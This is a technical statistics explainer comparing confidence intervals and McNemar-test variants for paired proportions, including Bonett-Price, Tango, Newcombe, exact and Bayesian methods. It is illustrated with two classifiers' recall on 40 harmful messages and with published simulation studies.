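The fractions (b + 1)/(n + 2) and (c + 1)/(n + 2) follow a rule much older than the interval. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the probability of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. Bonett and Price list "Laplace estimate" among their keywords. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure. For the share of messages that only A catches, the added success is the extra item in b and the added failure is the extra item in c. For the share that only B catches, the same two items count the other way round, so n grows by two, not four.

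The idea of using such estimates in a Wald interval comes from work on a single proportion. Agresti and Coull studied the score interval, which contains every value that is not rejected by a test whose standard error is computed from the value being tested. For X successes in n trials, the midpoint of the 95% score interval is (X + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. Rounding 3.84 up to 4 gives their advice to "add two successes and two failures" and then use the Wald formula. For a single proportion, then, the reason for adding four is that it nearly matches the center of a better but more complicated interval.

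That reason does not carry over to differences. Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, extended the method to two independent groups by adding one success and one failure to each. They wrote that they knew of no comparably simple motivation for it, apart from its similarity to a Bayesian interval, and they did not claim it was optimal. They tried adding zero, two, four, six and eight items in total, and chose four because it rarely gave poor coverage. With ten observations per group, the plain Wald interval had coverage below 93% in 88% of the cases they considered, compared with 9% after adding two items and 1% after adding four. PSI AIMS describes the Bonett-Price adjustment as the paired counterpart of this method. Bonett and Price also justify their adjustment on practical grounds, saying that it is easy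 to compute and performs about as well as the best available methods. Agresti and Min had earlier suggested a different paired version, which adds half an item to each of the four cells.

The paired version loses one benefit of the single-proportion method. Agresti and Coull attribute part of the Wald interval's failure to its midpoint, since the observed proportion is a poor center when the distribution is skewed. Their rule of adding two successes and two failures moves the center. If only A could win and none of the 40 messages were discordant, the rule would center the interval at 4.5 points and extend it to 10.7. In the Bonett-Price method, the added items cancel in the difference, so the interval stays centered at zero and extends only to 6.6.

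### Reading the added counts as a prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* derives Laplace's estimate from a uniform prior, under which every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The added items then act as a weak prior that carries the weight of two observations. They change the estimate little when there are 100 discordant messages but a lot when there are none.

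This reading helps explain why the method is stable, but it cannot be taken literally for paired data. If the share that only A catches and the share that only B catches both had uniform priors, each would average one half, so their sum would average one. The sum cannot exceed one, so it would always have to equal one, and the classifiers would disagree on every message. That is implausible for two classifiers built for the same job. Both imaginary items are disagreements, so they raise the discordance rate used in the platform's standard error from 17.5% to 21.4%. For near-identical classifiers, this makes the interval conservative, which is usually the safer way to be wrong.

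The added items also contain no information about the platform's messages. When b and c are both zero, the interval's whole width comes from the added items, and the 6.6-point margin is a convention that works well over many samples, not a measurement of how much these two classifiers differ. The method also doesn't guarantee 95% coverage, and its coverage sometimes dips to 93%. Agresti and Coull defend accepting such dips for a single proportion, arguing that most users care more about a method's average performance than its worst case. Exact intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage, but they typically deliver 98% or 99% and are therefore wider. Agresti and Caffo add that some applications require a guarantee and therefore a more conservative method.

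They also point out, half in jest, that their interval works without any data. The paired version does too. A platform with no harmful messages in its test set would have b + 1 = 1, c + 1 = 1 and n + 2 = 2, and its interval would run from −139 to 139 points. After the cut it runs from −100 to 100, which covers every possible gap.

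## How well does the Bonett-Price interval cover in published studies?

The coverage figures given so far for the Bonett-Price interval come from a few simple populations, in most of which only A can win. Published studies have tested the interval on many more populations and mostly find coverage close to or above 95%. The studies reach different conclusions about whether it is the best choice, partly because they simulated different populations and partly because some rank methods by average coverage and others by the lowest coverage observed.

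### Half an item or a whole one?

In 2005, Alan Agresti and Yongyi Min looked for a paired version of the add-four method by spreading a small number of extra items evenly over the four cells of the table. They tried totals from one to four and got the best results with two, or half an item per cell, according to *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. They also found this interval narrower than the score interval in small samples.

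Bonett and Price also add two items in total, but put both of them in the discordant cells. The Poisson calculation from the previous sections can show how much this matters. When there are many positives, the half-item interval is close to (b − c) ± 1.96√(b + c + 1), counted in messages, and the Bonett-Price interval has a 2 in place of the 1. Their coverage is:

| Discordant items expected | Equal recalls: half-item | Equal recalls: Bonett-Price | Only A wins: half-item | Only A wins: Bonett-Price |
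|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 99.95% | 86.4% | 99.98% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 96.4% |

The half-item and Bonett-Price intervals are both conservative when the recalls are equal, Bonett-Price slightly more so. They differ more when only classifier A can catch messages the other misses and the expected number of such messages is two. About 14% of samples then contain no discordant messages. For those samples, the half-item interval ends at 1.96 messages, just below the true gap of two, while the Bonett-Price interval ends at 2.77 and includes it. Bonett-Price therefore seems the better choice for near-identical classifiers.

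### Simulations with plenty of disagreement

Bonett and Price judged their interval to be as good as the best available methods. According to Romano and colleagues, the standard of comparison at the time was the score interval that Toshiro Tango published in 1998, which takes more computation. Inventors often evaluate their own methods favorably, so an outside test was useful, and Romano and colleagues presented one at the 2013 Joint Statistical Meetings.

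They compared the Wald, Bonett-Price and Tango intervals at five sample sizes, nine true gaps from −30 to 30 points, and nine correlations between the two outcomes, from −0.4 to 0.4. This gave 405 settings. With 100,000 simulated samples in each, the standard error of a coverage figure near 95% is only about 0.07 points. Mean coverage was:

| Pairs | Wald | Bonett-Price | Tango |
|---|---|---|---|
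| 10 | 89% | 97% | 95% |
| 50 | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 96% |

Romano and colleagues also counted how often each method's coverage fell between 92.5% and 97.5%, a range taken from a rule of thumb for hypothesis tests. Coverage was in this range in 96% of settings for the Bonett-Price interval, 80% for the Wald interval and 76% for the Tango interval. With ten pairs, it was in range in 80% of settings for the Bonett-Price interval and 1% for the Wald interval. With 50 pairs or more, it was in range in every setting for both.

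The Wald interval's good coverage from 50 pairs upward is consistent with the 63% coverage calculated earlier, because the classifiers in that calculation disagreed much less often than the pairs in these populations. In the only population for which the paper reports cell shares, 53% of pairs are discordant, so a sample of 50 would have about 26 discordant pairs. At its discordance rate of 17.5%, the platform would need about 150 harmful messages to get as many. The study supports using the Bonett-Price interval for very small samples, but it provides little evidence about classifiers that almost always agree.

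The result for Tango's score interval looks wrong. In large samples, the standard error in a score interval approaches the true one, so coverage should approach 95%. But when the gap was 30 points and the correlation 0.3 or 0.4, Tango's interval failed the standard at every sample size, including 1,000 pairs. The formula in the paper is the usual one, so the most likely explanation is an error in the simulation program, and this study shouldn't count against Tango's interval. The figures for the other two intervals fit theory, and I see no reason to doubt them.

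### Twenty-four methods compared

In 2014, Fagerland and colleagues published a comparison of 24 methods for paired proportions. For the difference between two proportions, they recommended Tango's score interval, the Bonett-Price interval, and an interval of Newcombe's that combines separate intervals for the two proportions. The last two have closed-form expressions, meaning that a formula gives the limits directly.

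In the simulations summarized in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods*, the Bonett-Price interval's coverage fell below 95% as samples grew. The half-item interval's coverage fell below 95% in small samples. The Wald interval's coverage was very poor with 15 pairs and only somewhat better with 40. Newcombe's and Tango's intervals were quite conservative in small samples, and both were wider than the Bonett-Price interval.

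In *Contingency tables*, Lydersen (2019), who co-wrote the 2014 comparison, ranks three criteria for choosing a confidence interval. Coverage comes first, and it should not fall "(much)" below the nominal level. Among intervals with similar coverage, Lydersen prefers the narrower, and then considers whether the misses fall evenly on both sides. The Bonett-Price interval does well under these criteria even though its coverage sometimes falls below 95%, because the shortfalls are small and it is narrower than its rivals. It would do worse if even misses came first, since most of the intervals that miss the true gap lie below it.

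Coverage can also fall below the nominal level for the other two recommended intervals. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity corrected score confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, point out that neither the score interval nor the hybrid interval, as Newcombe's is usually called, controls the coverage probability. They propose a corrected score interval.

Wenzel and Zapf simulated differences between paired sensitivities and, according to the same summary, recommended the plain Wald interval along with Tango's and a rank-based one. Their support for the Wald interval is hard to reconcile with the other studies' less favorable results unless most of their simulated samples had many discordant patients.

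### Small samples and lopsided wins

The study closest to the platform's problem is *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), the paper behind the evalstats package. It is about language-model tests with 15 to 100 items, a range that includes the platform's 40 harmful messages.

Arawjo simulated right-or-wrong scores at twelve pass rates from 2% to 98%, combined with three effect sizes (one of them zero) and seven levels of correlation between scores on the same item. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.95, whereas Romano and colleagues had gone no higher than 0.4. Arawjo used more levels at the high end because the median correlation on real benchmarks was about 0.75.

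Arawjo then added twelve populations in which nearly all the wins go to one model. In one, B alone passes 38.4% of the items and A alone passes 0.1%. In another, which resembles a comparison of two strong classifiers, both pass 90% of the items, B alone passes 8%, and A alone passes none. Arawjo's table includes a Wald interval for independent samples but not the paired one. An exact calculation for the strong-classifier population with 40 items gives coverage of 84% for the paired Wald interval and 96% for Bonett-Price.

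These are the simulated results for six of the methods, averaged over sample sizes except in the last column:

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting | Average width, points | Coverage with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 | 96.7% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 | 96.9% |
| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 28.0 | 95.7% |
| Paired Bayesian | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 | 95.7% |
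| May-Johnson with a floor | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21.4 | 95.5% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 | 88.6% |

The 1997 May-Johnson interval averaged only 81.7% coverage without the floor that apparently stops it from collapsing when the models never disagree. With the floor, it was the narrowest interval that held 95% coverage on average, and Arawjo calls it the clear standout. Arawjo still rejected it because its minimum coverage was 80%, and made Bonett-Price the default in evalstats.

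Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real benchmark results, treating the full-benchmark result as the truth. In these subsets, the Bonett-Price interval's average coverage fell from 98.2% with 15 items to 96.8% with 100, and it never dropped below 90% in any real or simulated setting.

### How much simulation noise is in the worst result?

Arawjo ran 300 simulated samples per setting, so a coverage figure near 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The lowest Bonett-Price coverage, 91.7%, means 275 of 300 intervals contained the true gap. If the true coverage were exactly 95%, a result that low would occur in about one setting in a hundred. The pass rates, correlations, effect sizes and sample sizes combine into more than a thousand settings, so the lowest figure is bound to be partly due to chance. The 91.7% figure is compatible with the dips to 93% calculated in the previous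 section.

For the same reason, the order of the top four methods by minimum coverage means little. Arawjo writes that Bonett-Price has better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian interval, but chance could easily produce the difference between their minimums, 275 and 267 out of 300. Bonett-Price's firmer advantages are its speed and its performance on larger samples. It takes about an eightieth of the computing time, and Arawjo found that the Bayesian method, which comes from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The May-Johnson interval's 80% coverage is more than ten standard errors below 95%, too far for noise to explain.

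### The verdict on the bootstrap

A bootstrap interval comes from redrawing the observed items many times and measuring how much the gap varies. Arawjo tested five versions on simulated right-or-wrong data. None reached 95% average coverage at any sample size, and the best reached only 91.5% even with 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

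The bootstrap fails for much the same reason as the Wald interval. If the classifiers agree on every observed item, they also agree on every item in every resample, so the interval has zero width. If A alone catches four of the 40 harmful messages and B alone catches none, the gap is zero only in the 1.5% of resamples that leave out all four. The 95% percentile interval cuts off 2.5% at each end, so it excludes zero even though the classifiers differ on only four messages. *Lost in the Request* gives this kind of overconfidence as a reason to use the exact McNemar test when the classifiers disagree on few items.

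The percentile bootstrap did better on real benchmarks, covering 83.0% of the time with 15 items and 95.5% with 100, where all five versions covered between 94.5% and 96.9%. Kotawala simulated larger question sets and found that a bootstrap test detected real gaps as often as the standard McNemar test, 79% of the time against a theoretical 80%. So Arawjo's advice is sound for very small tests and for models that rarely differ, but 100 items is not a natural boundary, because the bootstrap can work with fewer items when the models often disagree and fail with far more when they almost never do.

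### Average coverage or worst case?

In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval has the highest minimum coverage of the six methods in the table, but its average coverage is the furthest above 95%. The floored May-Johnson interval has the average closest to 95% but the second-lowest minimum.

Choosing by Arawjo's own summary measure, the interval score, would also have favored May-Johnson. The score is an interval's width plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. May-Johnson scored 0.245 against 0.278 for Bonett-Price on simulated data, and 0.330 against 0.351 on real data. ratesci instead recommends a skewness-corrected score interval because its coverage is right on average and its misses fall evenly on both sides.

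Average coverage depends on the mix of settings in a study. When the expected number of discordant items is one, the Wald interval covers 99.8% of the time if the recalls are equal and 63.2% if A is the correct classifier on every discordant item. A study that weighted the two cases equally would report 81.5%. If nine in ten of its settings had equal recalls, it would report 96.1%, and the Wald interval would look fine. Good coverage in settings with many discordant items doesn't help a platform that only compares successive versions of one classifier, because those comparisons all have few discordant items.

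The minimum coverage also depends on which extreme settings the researcher included, and noise alone tends to lower it as the number of settings grows. It can come from a setting where the misses do no harm, as the Wald interval's minimum did in Newcombe's calculations. For near-identical classifiers, the most useful figure is the coverage in settings with a similar expected number of discordant items.

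### Does the extra width hide real gaps?

An interval that covers 98% of the time is wider than a 95% interval needs to be, which makes it more likely to include zero when the gap is real. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval detected a real gap 20.4% of the time and Tango's interval 25.8%. When there was no gap, the Bonett-Price interval wrongly reported one 1.2% of the time and Tango's 2.3%, both well under the permitted 5%. The objection therefore has some force, because the Bonett-Price interval detected about a fifth fewer real gaps than Tango's while reducing an error rate that was already low.

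Arawjo shows the effect of this caution with an example in which a small language model sorted 120 support tickets using eight different prompts. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate small tests. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, so Arawjo widened all the intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. At least one of the 28 intervals missed its true difference in about 90% of draws with the bootstrap method and in 0.6% with Bonett-Price.

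The Bonett-Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets they ruled it out in 97%, and in 1,500 draws they never ruled out the best one. Eighty tickets are two thirds of the full set, so if Arawjo drew them without replacement, the results would vary less than with new sets of 80 tickets, and 97% may be too high.

The lost detections matter more to an analyst who will switch to A only if the interval excludes zero than to one who reads the interval as a range of plausible gaps. For the second analyst, the difference between the platform's Wald margin of 12.4 points and its Bonett-Price margin of 13.5 is small. A false claim of a gap could lead the platform to replace a classifier for no benefit, and it might never run the comparison again. More data can still reveal a missed gap, but until then B would let through harmful messages that A would have caught.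 If the analyst is more worried about that delay than about a false claim, Tango's interval is a reasonable alternative, since its lowest coverage was within simulation noise of the Bonett-Price minimum.

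## Which other intervals and tests could be used instead?

The Bonett-Price interval keeps the Wald formula but adjusts the counts that go into it. Most alternatives replace the formula, and they differ most when b or c is zero. The table gives six intervals, in points, for three results the platform might have seen. A catches 34 of the 40 harmful messages in all three.

| Interval | A alone catches 6, B alone 1 | A alone catches 4, B alone 0 | No disagreements |
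|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.1 to 24.9 | 0.7 to 19.3 | 0 to 0 |
| Bonett-Price | −1.6 to 25.4 | −1.5 to 20.6 | −6.6 to 6.6 |
| Tango | −0.6 to 27.2 | 0.4 to 23.1 | −8.8 to 8.8 |
| Newcombe | −1.1 to 26.3 | −0.9 to 21.7 | −7.7 to 7.7 |
| Conditional "exact" | −2.8 to 17.4 | −2.0 to 10.0 | 0 to 0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 25.0 | 2.5 to 20.0 | 0 to 0 |

### Tango's score interval

A score interval contains every gap that a test would not reject. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, worked out the version for paired data. Take a candidate gap Δ. Among all pairs of shares u (only A catches the message) and v (only B does) that differ by exactly Δ, find the pair that fits the observed counts best. Then compute the standard error from those shares instead of the observed ones. In the form given by *Interval Estimation for the 'Net Promoter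 Score'* (2016), the 95% interval contains every Δ for which

|(b − c)/n − Δ| / √((u + v − Δ²)/n) < 1.96.

The standard error now depends on the candidate gap. For the platform, it is 6.6 points at a gap of zero and 7.5 points at a gap of 27, because a gap that large would require more discordant messages. The interval therefore extends 14.7 points above the estimate and 13.1 below it, which is appropriate because the distribution of small counts has a long right tail. The Bonett-Price interval extends further below the estimate than above it.

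When b and c are both zero, the limits of Tango's interval are ±3.84/(n + 3.84), or ±8.8 points for 40 messages. This matches the exact limit for a single proportion, whereas the Bonett-Price limit was smaller. If only A can win and positives are plentiful, the Poisson calculation from earlier sections puts the coverage of Tango's interval at 99.6% with one expected discordant message, 96.6% with three and 96.3% with ten. Its lowest coverage is about 93%, similar to that of the Bonett-Price interval.

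Tango's interval still relies on the normal approximation, which is its weakness. At Δ = 0 its formula reduces to the McNemar statistic, so the interval excludes zero even if the classifiers disagree on just four items, provided the same one is right each time. The Bonett-Price interval is more cautious in that case.

Finding the limits of Tango's interval used to require trial and error on a computer. *A non-iterative implementation of Tango's score confidence interval* (Yang, 2013) gives a formula for calculating them directly. The older May-Johnson interval simplifies the calculation by holding u + v at its observed value for every candidate difference. It is easy to compute, but when b and c are both zero, that observed value is zero and the interval has zero width.

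### The skewness-corrected version

ratesci, Peter Laud's R package, makes two changes to Tango's method. One multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1), which corrects the small bias described earlier. The other adjusts for the skewness of the score statistic, which evens out the misses on the two sides. According to the version history on R-universe, this became the package's default for paired differences in June 2025.

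The evidence for this method is still thin. The package's documentation includes coverage plots that support it, some for 40 pairs with a correlation of 0.25, but the manual on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, lists the paper on paired proportions as under review in 2026. Laud (2025) is a published note on a related problem, the ratio of two paired rates, and doesn't establish how well the method works for a difference.

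### Newcombe's interval

Newcombe's preferred simple method starts with a separate Wilson score interval for each classifier's recall. For the platform, these intervals run from 70.9% to 92.9% for A and from 57.2% to 83.9% for B.

The gap would be smaller than estimated if A's recall were lower than observed, B's were higher, or both. A's lower limit is 14.1 points below its observed recall, and B's upper limit is 11.4 points above its own. If the two recalls were independent, the distances would combine like the sides of a right triangle. Because they are correlated, the formula subtracts a term, and the lower limit is

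12.5 − √(14.1² − 2 × 0.45 × 14.1 × 11.4 + 11.4²) = −1.1 points.

The upper limit uses the other two distances in the same way. The 0.45 estimates the correlation between the classifiers' results. The raw estimate is (ad − bc) divided by the square root of the product of the table's four row and column totals, which gives 0.53. If ad − bc is positive, Newcombe first reduces it by n/2, but not below zero, which lowers the estimate to 0.45.

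That subtraction matters a lot when the classifiers agree. Suppose both caught the same 20 messages and missed the same 20. The raw correlation would be 1 and would give an interval of zero width, but with the subtraction the interval extends 4.7 points on either side of zero. In Newcombe's calculations, the subtraction raised the method's lowest coverage from 63.9% to 90.3%, and mean coverage was 96.7%.

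Newcombe's interval depends on the split between a and d, even though that split carries no information about the gap. With no disagreements among 40 messages, the margin is 4.7 points if each classifier caught half of them, 7.7 if each caught 34, and 8.8 if each caught all 40. Newcombe's interval works well on average, but this dependence is a reason to prefer Tango's when software for both is available.

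### Why the "exact" conditional interval does badly

A caught six of the seven messages on which the classifiers disagreed. If we treat the number of discordant messages as fixed, b follows a binomial distribution, and an exact 95% interval for A's share of the wins runs from 42.1% to 99.6%. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) converts this interval to one for the odds ratio b/c, which is 6 here, with limits of 0.73 and 276. Both intervals have at least 95% coverage.

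The conditional method converts the share into a gap by doubling it, subtracting one, and multiplying by the observed discordance rate of 7/40. This gives an interval of −2.8 to 17.4 points. The multiplication treats 17.5% as the true discordance rate, although seven messages out of 40 give only a rough estimate. So the interval can't include gaps above 17.5 points, while all the other methods in the table allow gaps of around 25.

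When c is zero, the upper limit for A's share is 100%, so the upper limit for the gap is b/n, the estimate itself. Raising the confidence level to 99% or 99.9% doesn't change this limit. If B can never win, c is zero in every sample, and the interval misses the true gap whenever A gets fewer wins than expected. When A is expected to get ten wins, the interval's coverage is only 51.5%, compared with 92.6% for the Wald interval.

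In Newcombe's calculations, about 26% of tables had a zero in exactly one discordant cell. The conditional interval had a mean coverage of 78.2%, compared with 85.4% for the Wald interval, and lay entirely below the true gap in 20.8% of samples. The method is called "exact" because of how it treats A's share of the wins, but its guarantee no longer holds once that share is converted to a gap.

### Exact unconditional intervals

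An unconditional method lets the number of discordant items vary, as it would in a new sample. It can then guarantee coverage for the gap itself, but it requires much more computation.

Shan and Wang (2013), in *ExactCIdiff*, describe an R package that computes exact intervals. It ranks every possible combination of b and c (861 of them with 40 messages) by how strongly it favors one side. It then sets the limits so that coverage is high enough even at the least favorable discordance rate. A two-sided 95% interval is the overlap of two one-sided 97.5% intervals. When b and c are both zero and n is 40, such an interval must extend at least 8.8 points either way. If it were shorter, a true gap just beyond the limit would make b and c both zero more than 2.5% of the time, and the interval would miss the gap each time.

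An exact interval can be only modestly wider than an approximate one. Shan and Wang's example compares 32 marijuana users with 32 matched controls, with 9 discordant pairs on one side and 3 on the other. The exact interval runs from −3.6 to 39.5 points, while the Bonett-Price interval for the same counts would run from −3.1 to 38.4. The extra width is greater when there is little disagreement. Newcombe tested a related method that computes tail probabilities at the best-fitting discordance rate, not the worst one. For 100 pairs with 2% discordance and no gap, its average width was 9.3 points, compared with 6.5 for his simpler method and 5.0 for Wald.

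Computation limits the package to small and medium samples. *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021) instead starts from an existing interval and modifies it repeatedly until its lowest coverage is high enough. In an example with three starting intervals, this took 18 to 20 rounds. The version that started from Bonett-Price had a large total length, partly because Bonett-Price gives tied limits to some tables.

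### What the bootstrap can't see

The percentile bootstrap treats the observed table as if it were the whole population. The variance of the resampled gap is (b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n², which equals the squared Wald standard error, so the bootstrap interval for the platform, 0 to 25 points, is almost the same as the Wald interval.

The bootstrap interval has zero width when the classifiers never disagree. When c is zero, it also can't extend below zero, because no resample can show B ahead. For example, with one message caught only by A and none only by B, it runs from 0 to 7.5 points. Using a million resamples instead of 1,000 just calculates the same interval more precisely.

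Bayesian methods avoid both problems because they combine the sample with a prior distribution.

### The Bayesian paired model

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, who wrote *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, proposed a Bayesian model for two language models answering the same questions. It works as follows for the platform:

1. Draw a recall for A and a recall for B, each uniformly from 0 to 1, and a correlation from a distribution that favors positive values.
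2. Imagine that each message gives each classifier a score from a normal distribution. The two scores have the drawn correlation, and a classifier catches the message if its score is above zero. This determines the probabilities of the four cells of the table.
3. Compute how probable the observed table (28, 6, 1, 5) is under those four probabilities, and use the result as a weight.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, then resample the drawn pairs of recalls in proportion to their weights. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

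The result is a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the gap, given the model and the prior. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The same draws give the probability that A has the higher recall. The interval has a positive width even when b and c are both zero, because many pairs of unequal recalls are compatible with a table with no disagreements.

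Bowyer and colleagues tested the model on simulated data. They drew 100 sets of true values from the prior and, for each set, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and checked coverage at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. At small sizes, the paired Bayesian interval had coverage close to the nominal level, while the Wald-type and bootstrap intervals had coverage far below it.

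The main simulation gives the Bayesian method a large advantage because it draws the true values from the same prior that the analyst uses, which guarantees correct average coverage apart from computational error. The further simulations, in which the true values came from other distributions or were fixed, are more informative. In these, the Bayesian interval's coverage approached the nominal level at least as quickly as the Wald-type interval's. With fixed true accuracies, the two methods had similar coverage when the models were equal, but the Bayesian one held up better as the gap grew to 3 and then 8 points. This fits the earlier finding that a check with equal classifiers hides the Wald interval's faults.

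The paired simulations also did not include Tango's interval or the Bonett-Price interval, so they are evidence only against the Wald interval and the bootstrap. Arawjo's simulations, which included Tango's and the Bonett-Price intervals, showed much smaller differences.

The prior favors classifiers that differ widely. With two uniform recalls, the expected distance between them is 33 percentage points. The correlation between the underlying scores averages one third and has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 0.9. Under these assumptions, the classifiers disagree on about 45% of items on average, compared with 17.5% for the platform and far less for two versions of one classifier. The simulated test sets with 100 questions therefore had about 45 discordant ones on average, so we can learn little from the results about near-identical classifiers.

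Such classifiers also create a computational problem, because few of the 10,000 draws resemble the data and a handful get nearly all the weight. This may be why Arawjo found that the method performs worse on larger test sets. An analyst who uses it to compare versions of one classifier should choose a prior that favors high correlations, draw many more samples, and report how the interval changes under a different prior.

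### Four more versions of the McNemar test

The McNemar test described so far is the asymptotic version, which compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with the normal curve. At least four other versions exist.

The exact conditional test, which gave the platform a p-value of 0.125, replaces the normal curve with the binomial distribution for b + c fair coin tosses. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of exactly six wins for A, 7/128, from this p-value to get 0.070. The continuity-corrected version of the normal test subtracts one from the difference before dividing, which gives (5 − 1)/√7 = 1.51 and a p-value of 0.131. The exact unconditional test considers all possible tables with n items and takes the highest p-value over all discordance rates.

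Fagerland and colleagues calculated the error rates of all five tests in 9,595 scenarios with equal true rates, covering 10 to 100 pairs and five strengths of association. They also calculated how many pairs each test needs to detect a real gap 80% of the time.

| Test | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Pairs needed for a 25-point gap | p-value for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
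| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 | 0.059 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 | 0.131 |
| Exact conditional | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 | 0.125 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 | 0.070 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 | 0.081 |

The exact conditional test is conservative because few splits of the discordant messages can reach significance. With seven discordant messages, only a 7–0 split is significant, which happens 1.6% of the time if the recalls are equal. The mid-p test rejects at 5–0, while the exact test needs 6–0. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate would be 6.25% if exactly five messages were always discordant, but the number varies between samples, and the overall rate stayed below 5% in every scenario.

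The asymptotic test's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by much. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p or exact unconditional test in any situation, accept the asymptotic test if small violations are tolerable, and advise against the other two. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating clinical AI models, notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p test in small to moderate samples. The scenarios gave a lot of weight to true rates near 0 or 1, where all five tests are more cautious, so typical false-alarm rates are probably closer to 5% than these averages.

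A larger sample doesn't remove the differences between the tests if disagreements remain few. In an example from Fagerland and colleagues, 16 of 161 myeloma patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The asymptotic p-value is 0.033, the mid-p value 0.035 and the exact one 0.053.

Analysts should also check which version their software runs. R's standard function applies the continuity correction by default. In an example of Fay's with a nine-to-two split, the p-value is 0.070 with the correction and 0.035 without it.

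### When an interval and a test disagree

None of the five tests rejects equal recall for the platform, but the Wald interval excludes zero. An interval and a test are guaranteed to agree only if the interval contains exactly the values the test would not reject.

Tango's interval excludes zero exactly when the asymptotic McNemar test is significant. PSI AIMS notes that the same is true of the skewness-corrected interval without the n/(n − 1) factor, while the version with the factor matches a slightly modified test. In the PSI AIMS example of 46 patients, the discordant pairs split 15 to 6, giving a McNemar statistic of 1.964, just above the cutoff. Tango's interval and the skewness-corrected interval without the factor both start at 0.04 points. Adding the factor lowers the start to −0.19 points.

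The agreement also holds for gaps other than zero. For example, a platform might want to show that a cheaper classifier's recall is at most 5 points below the current one's. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* notes that Nam's test, the standard one for such questions, uses the same score function as Tango's interval, so the two give consistent answers.

The conditional interval excludes zero exactly when the exact McNemar test rejects, but it misses the true gap more than 20% of the time in Newcombe's calculations. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs*, a 2021 paper by Michael Fay and Keith Lumbard, gives a better interval to use with the exact test. Their interval also excludes zero exactly when the test rejects, but it allows for uncertainty in the discordance rate as well as in A's share of the wins. They conjecture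 that its coverage is never below the nominal level, which their extensive calculations support but do not prove.

The R package exact2x2 implements the method. Fay and Lumbard, in *Exact McNemar (Paired Binary) Test with Difference in Proportions*, say that the method is faster than exact unconditional methods, though those may be more powerful. For the platform, the interval must include zero because the exact p-value is 0.125.

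### Side by side on a published example

The data on children tested before and after a stem cell transplant have become a standard example for these methods. The counts are a = 1, b = 1, c = 7 and d = 12, so 2 of 21 children had over-reactive airways before the transplant and 8 afterward. The gap, before minus after, is −28.57 points. The limits below, in points, come from ratesci's documentation, except for the last row, which follows from Newcombe's formula for the conditional interval.

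| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −51.97 | −5.17 | 46.8 |
| Half an item per cell (Agresti and Min) | −49.32 | −2.85 | 46.5 |
| Bonett-Price | −50.84 | −1.34 | 49.5 |
| Tango | −51.72 | −2.60 | 49.1 |
| Skewness-corrected, without n/(n − 1) | −52.29 | −2.62 | 49.7 |
| Skewness-corrected, with n/(n − 1) | −52.81 | −1.84 | 51.0 |
| Newcombe | −50.69 | −2.56 | 48.1 |
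| Newcombe with Jeffreys intervals | −51.05 | −3.24 | 47.8 |
| Conditional "exact" | −37.85 | 2.02 | 39.9 |

The Jeffreys variant of Newcombe's method replaces the two Wilson intervals with Bayesian ones. According to ratesci, it is preferable to the original, but its coverage is worse than that of the skewness-corrected score method.

All the methods except the conditional interval put the rise between a few points and about 50. The choice among them moves the upper limit by less than 4 points, which is small compared with a width of nearly 50. The choice matters mainly to someone who wants to know whether the interval excludes zero. The Wald interval has the lower limit furthest from zero, so it makes the evidence look strongest.

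A continuity correction can make an interval include zero when the uncorrected interval excludes it. With ratesci's correction, Tango's interval runs from −56.13 to 3.07 points and Newcombe's from −53.08 to 0.82, so both include zero, but the corrected Wald interval still excludes it. These corrections make sense for an analyst who wants an interval as conservative as the exact test, but they widen intervals that were already conservative in many small samples.

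### Choosing a method

For a formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell, Bonett-Price is the best choice, since it avoids the Wald interval's zero width.

Tango's interval offers the best balance of coverage and width for an analyst with suitable software. It is asymmetric in the right direction, always agrees with the asymptotic McNemar test, and has been studied independently for longer than the skewness-corrected version. With fewer than about six discordant items, though, the fact that Tango's interval excludes zero is not enough reason to report a gap. Newcombe's interval is a reasonable substitute if the software offers it but not Tango's.

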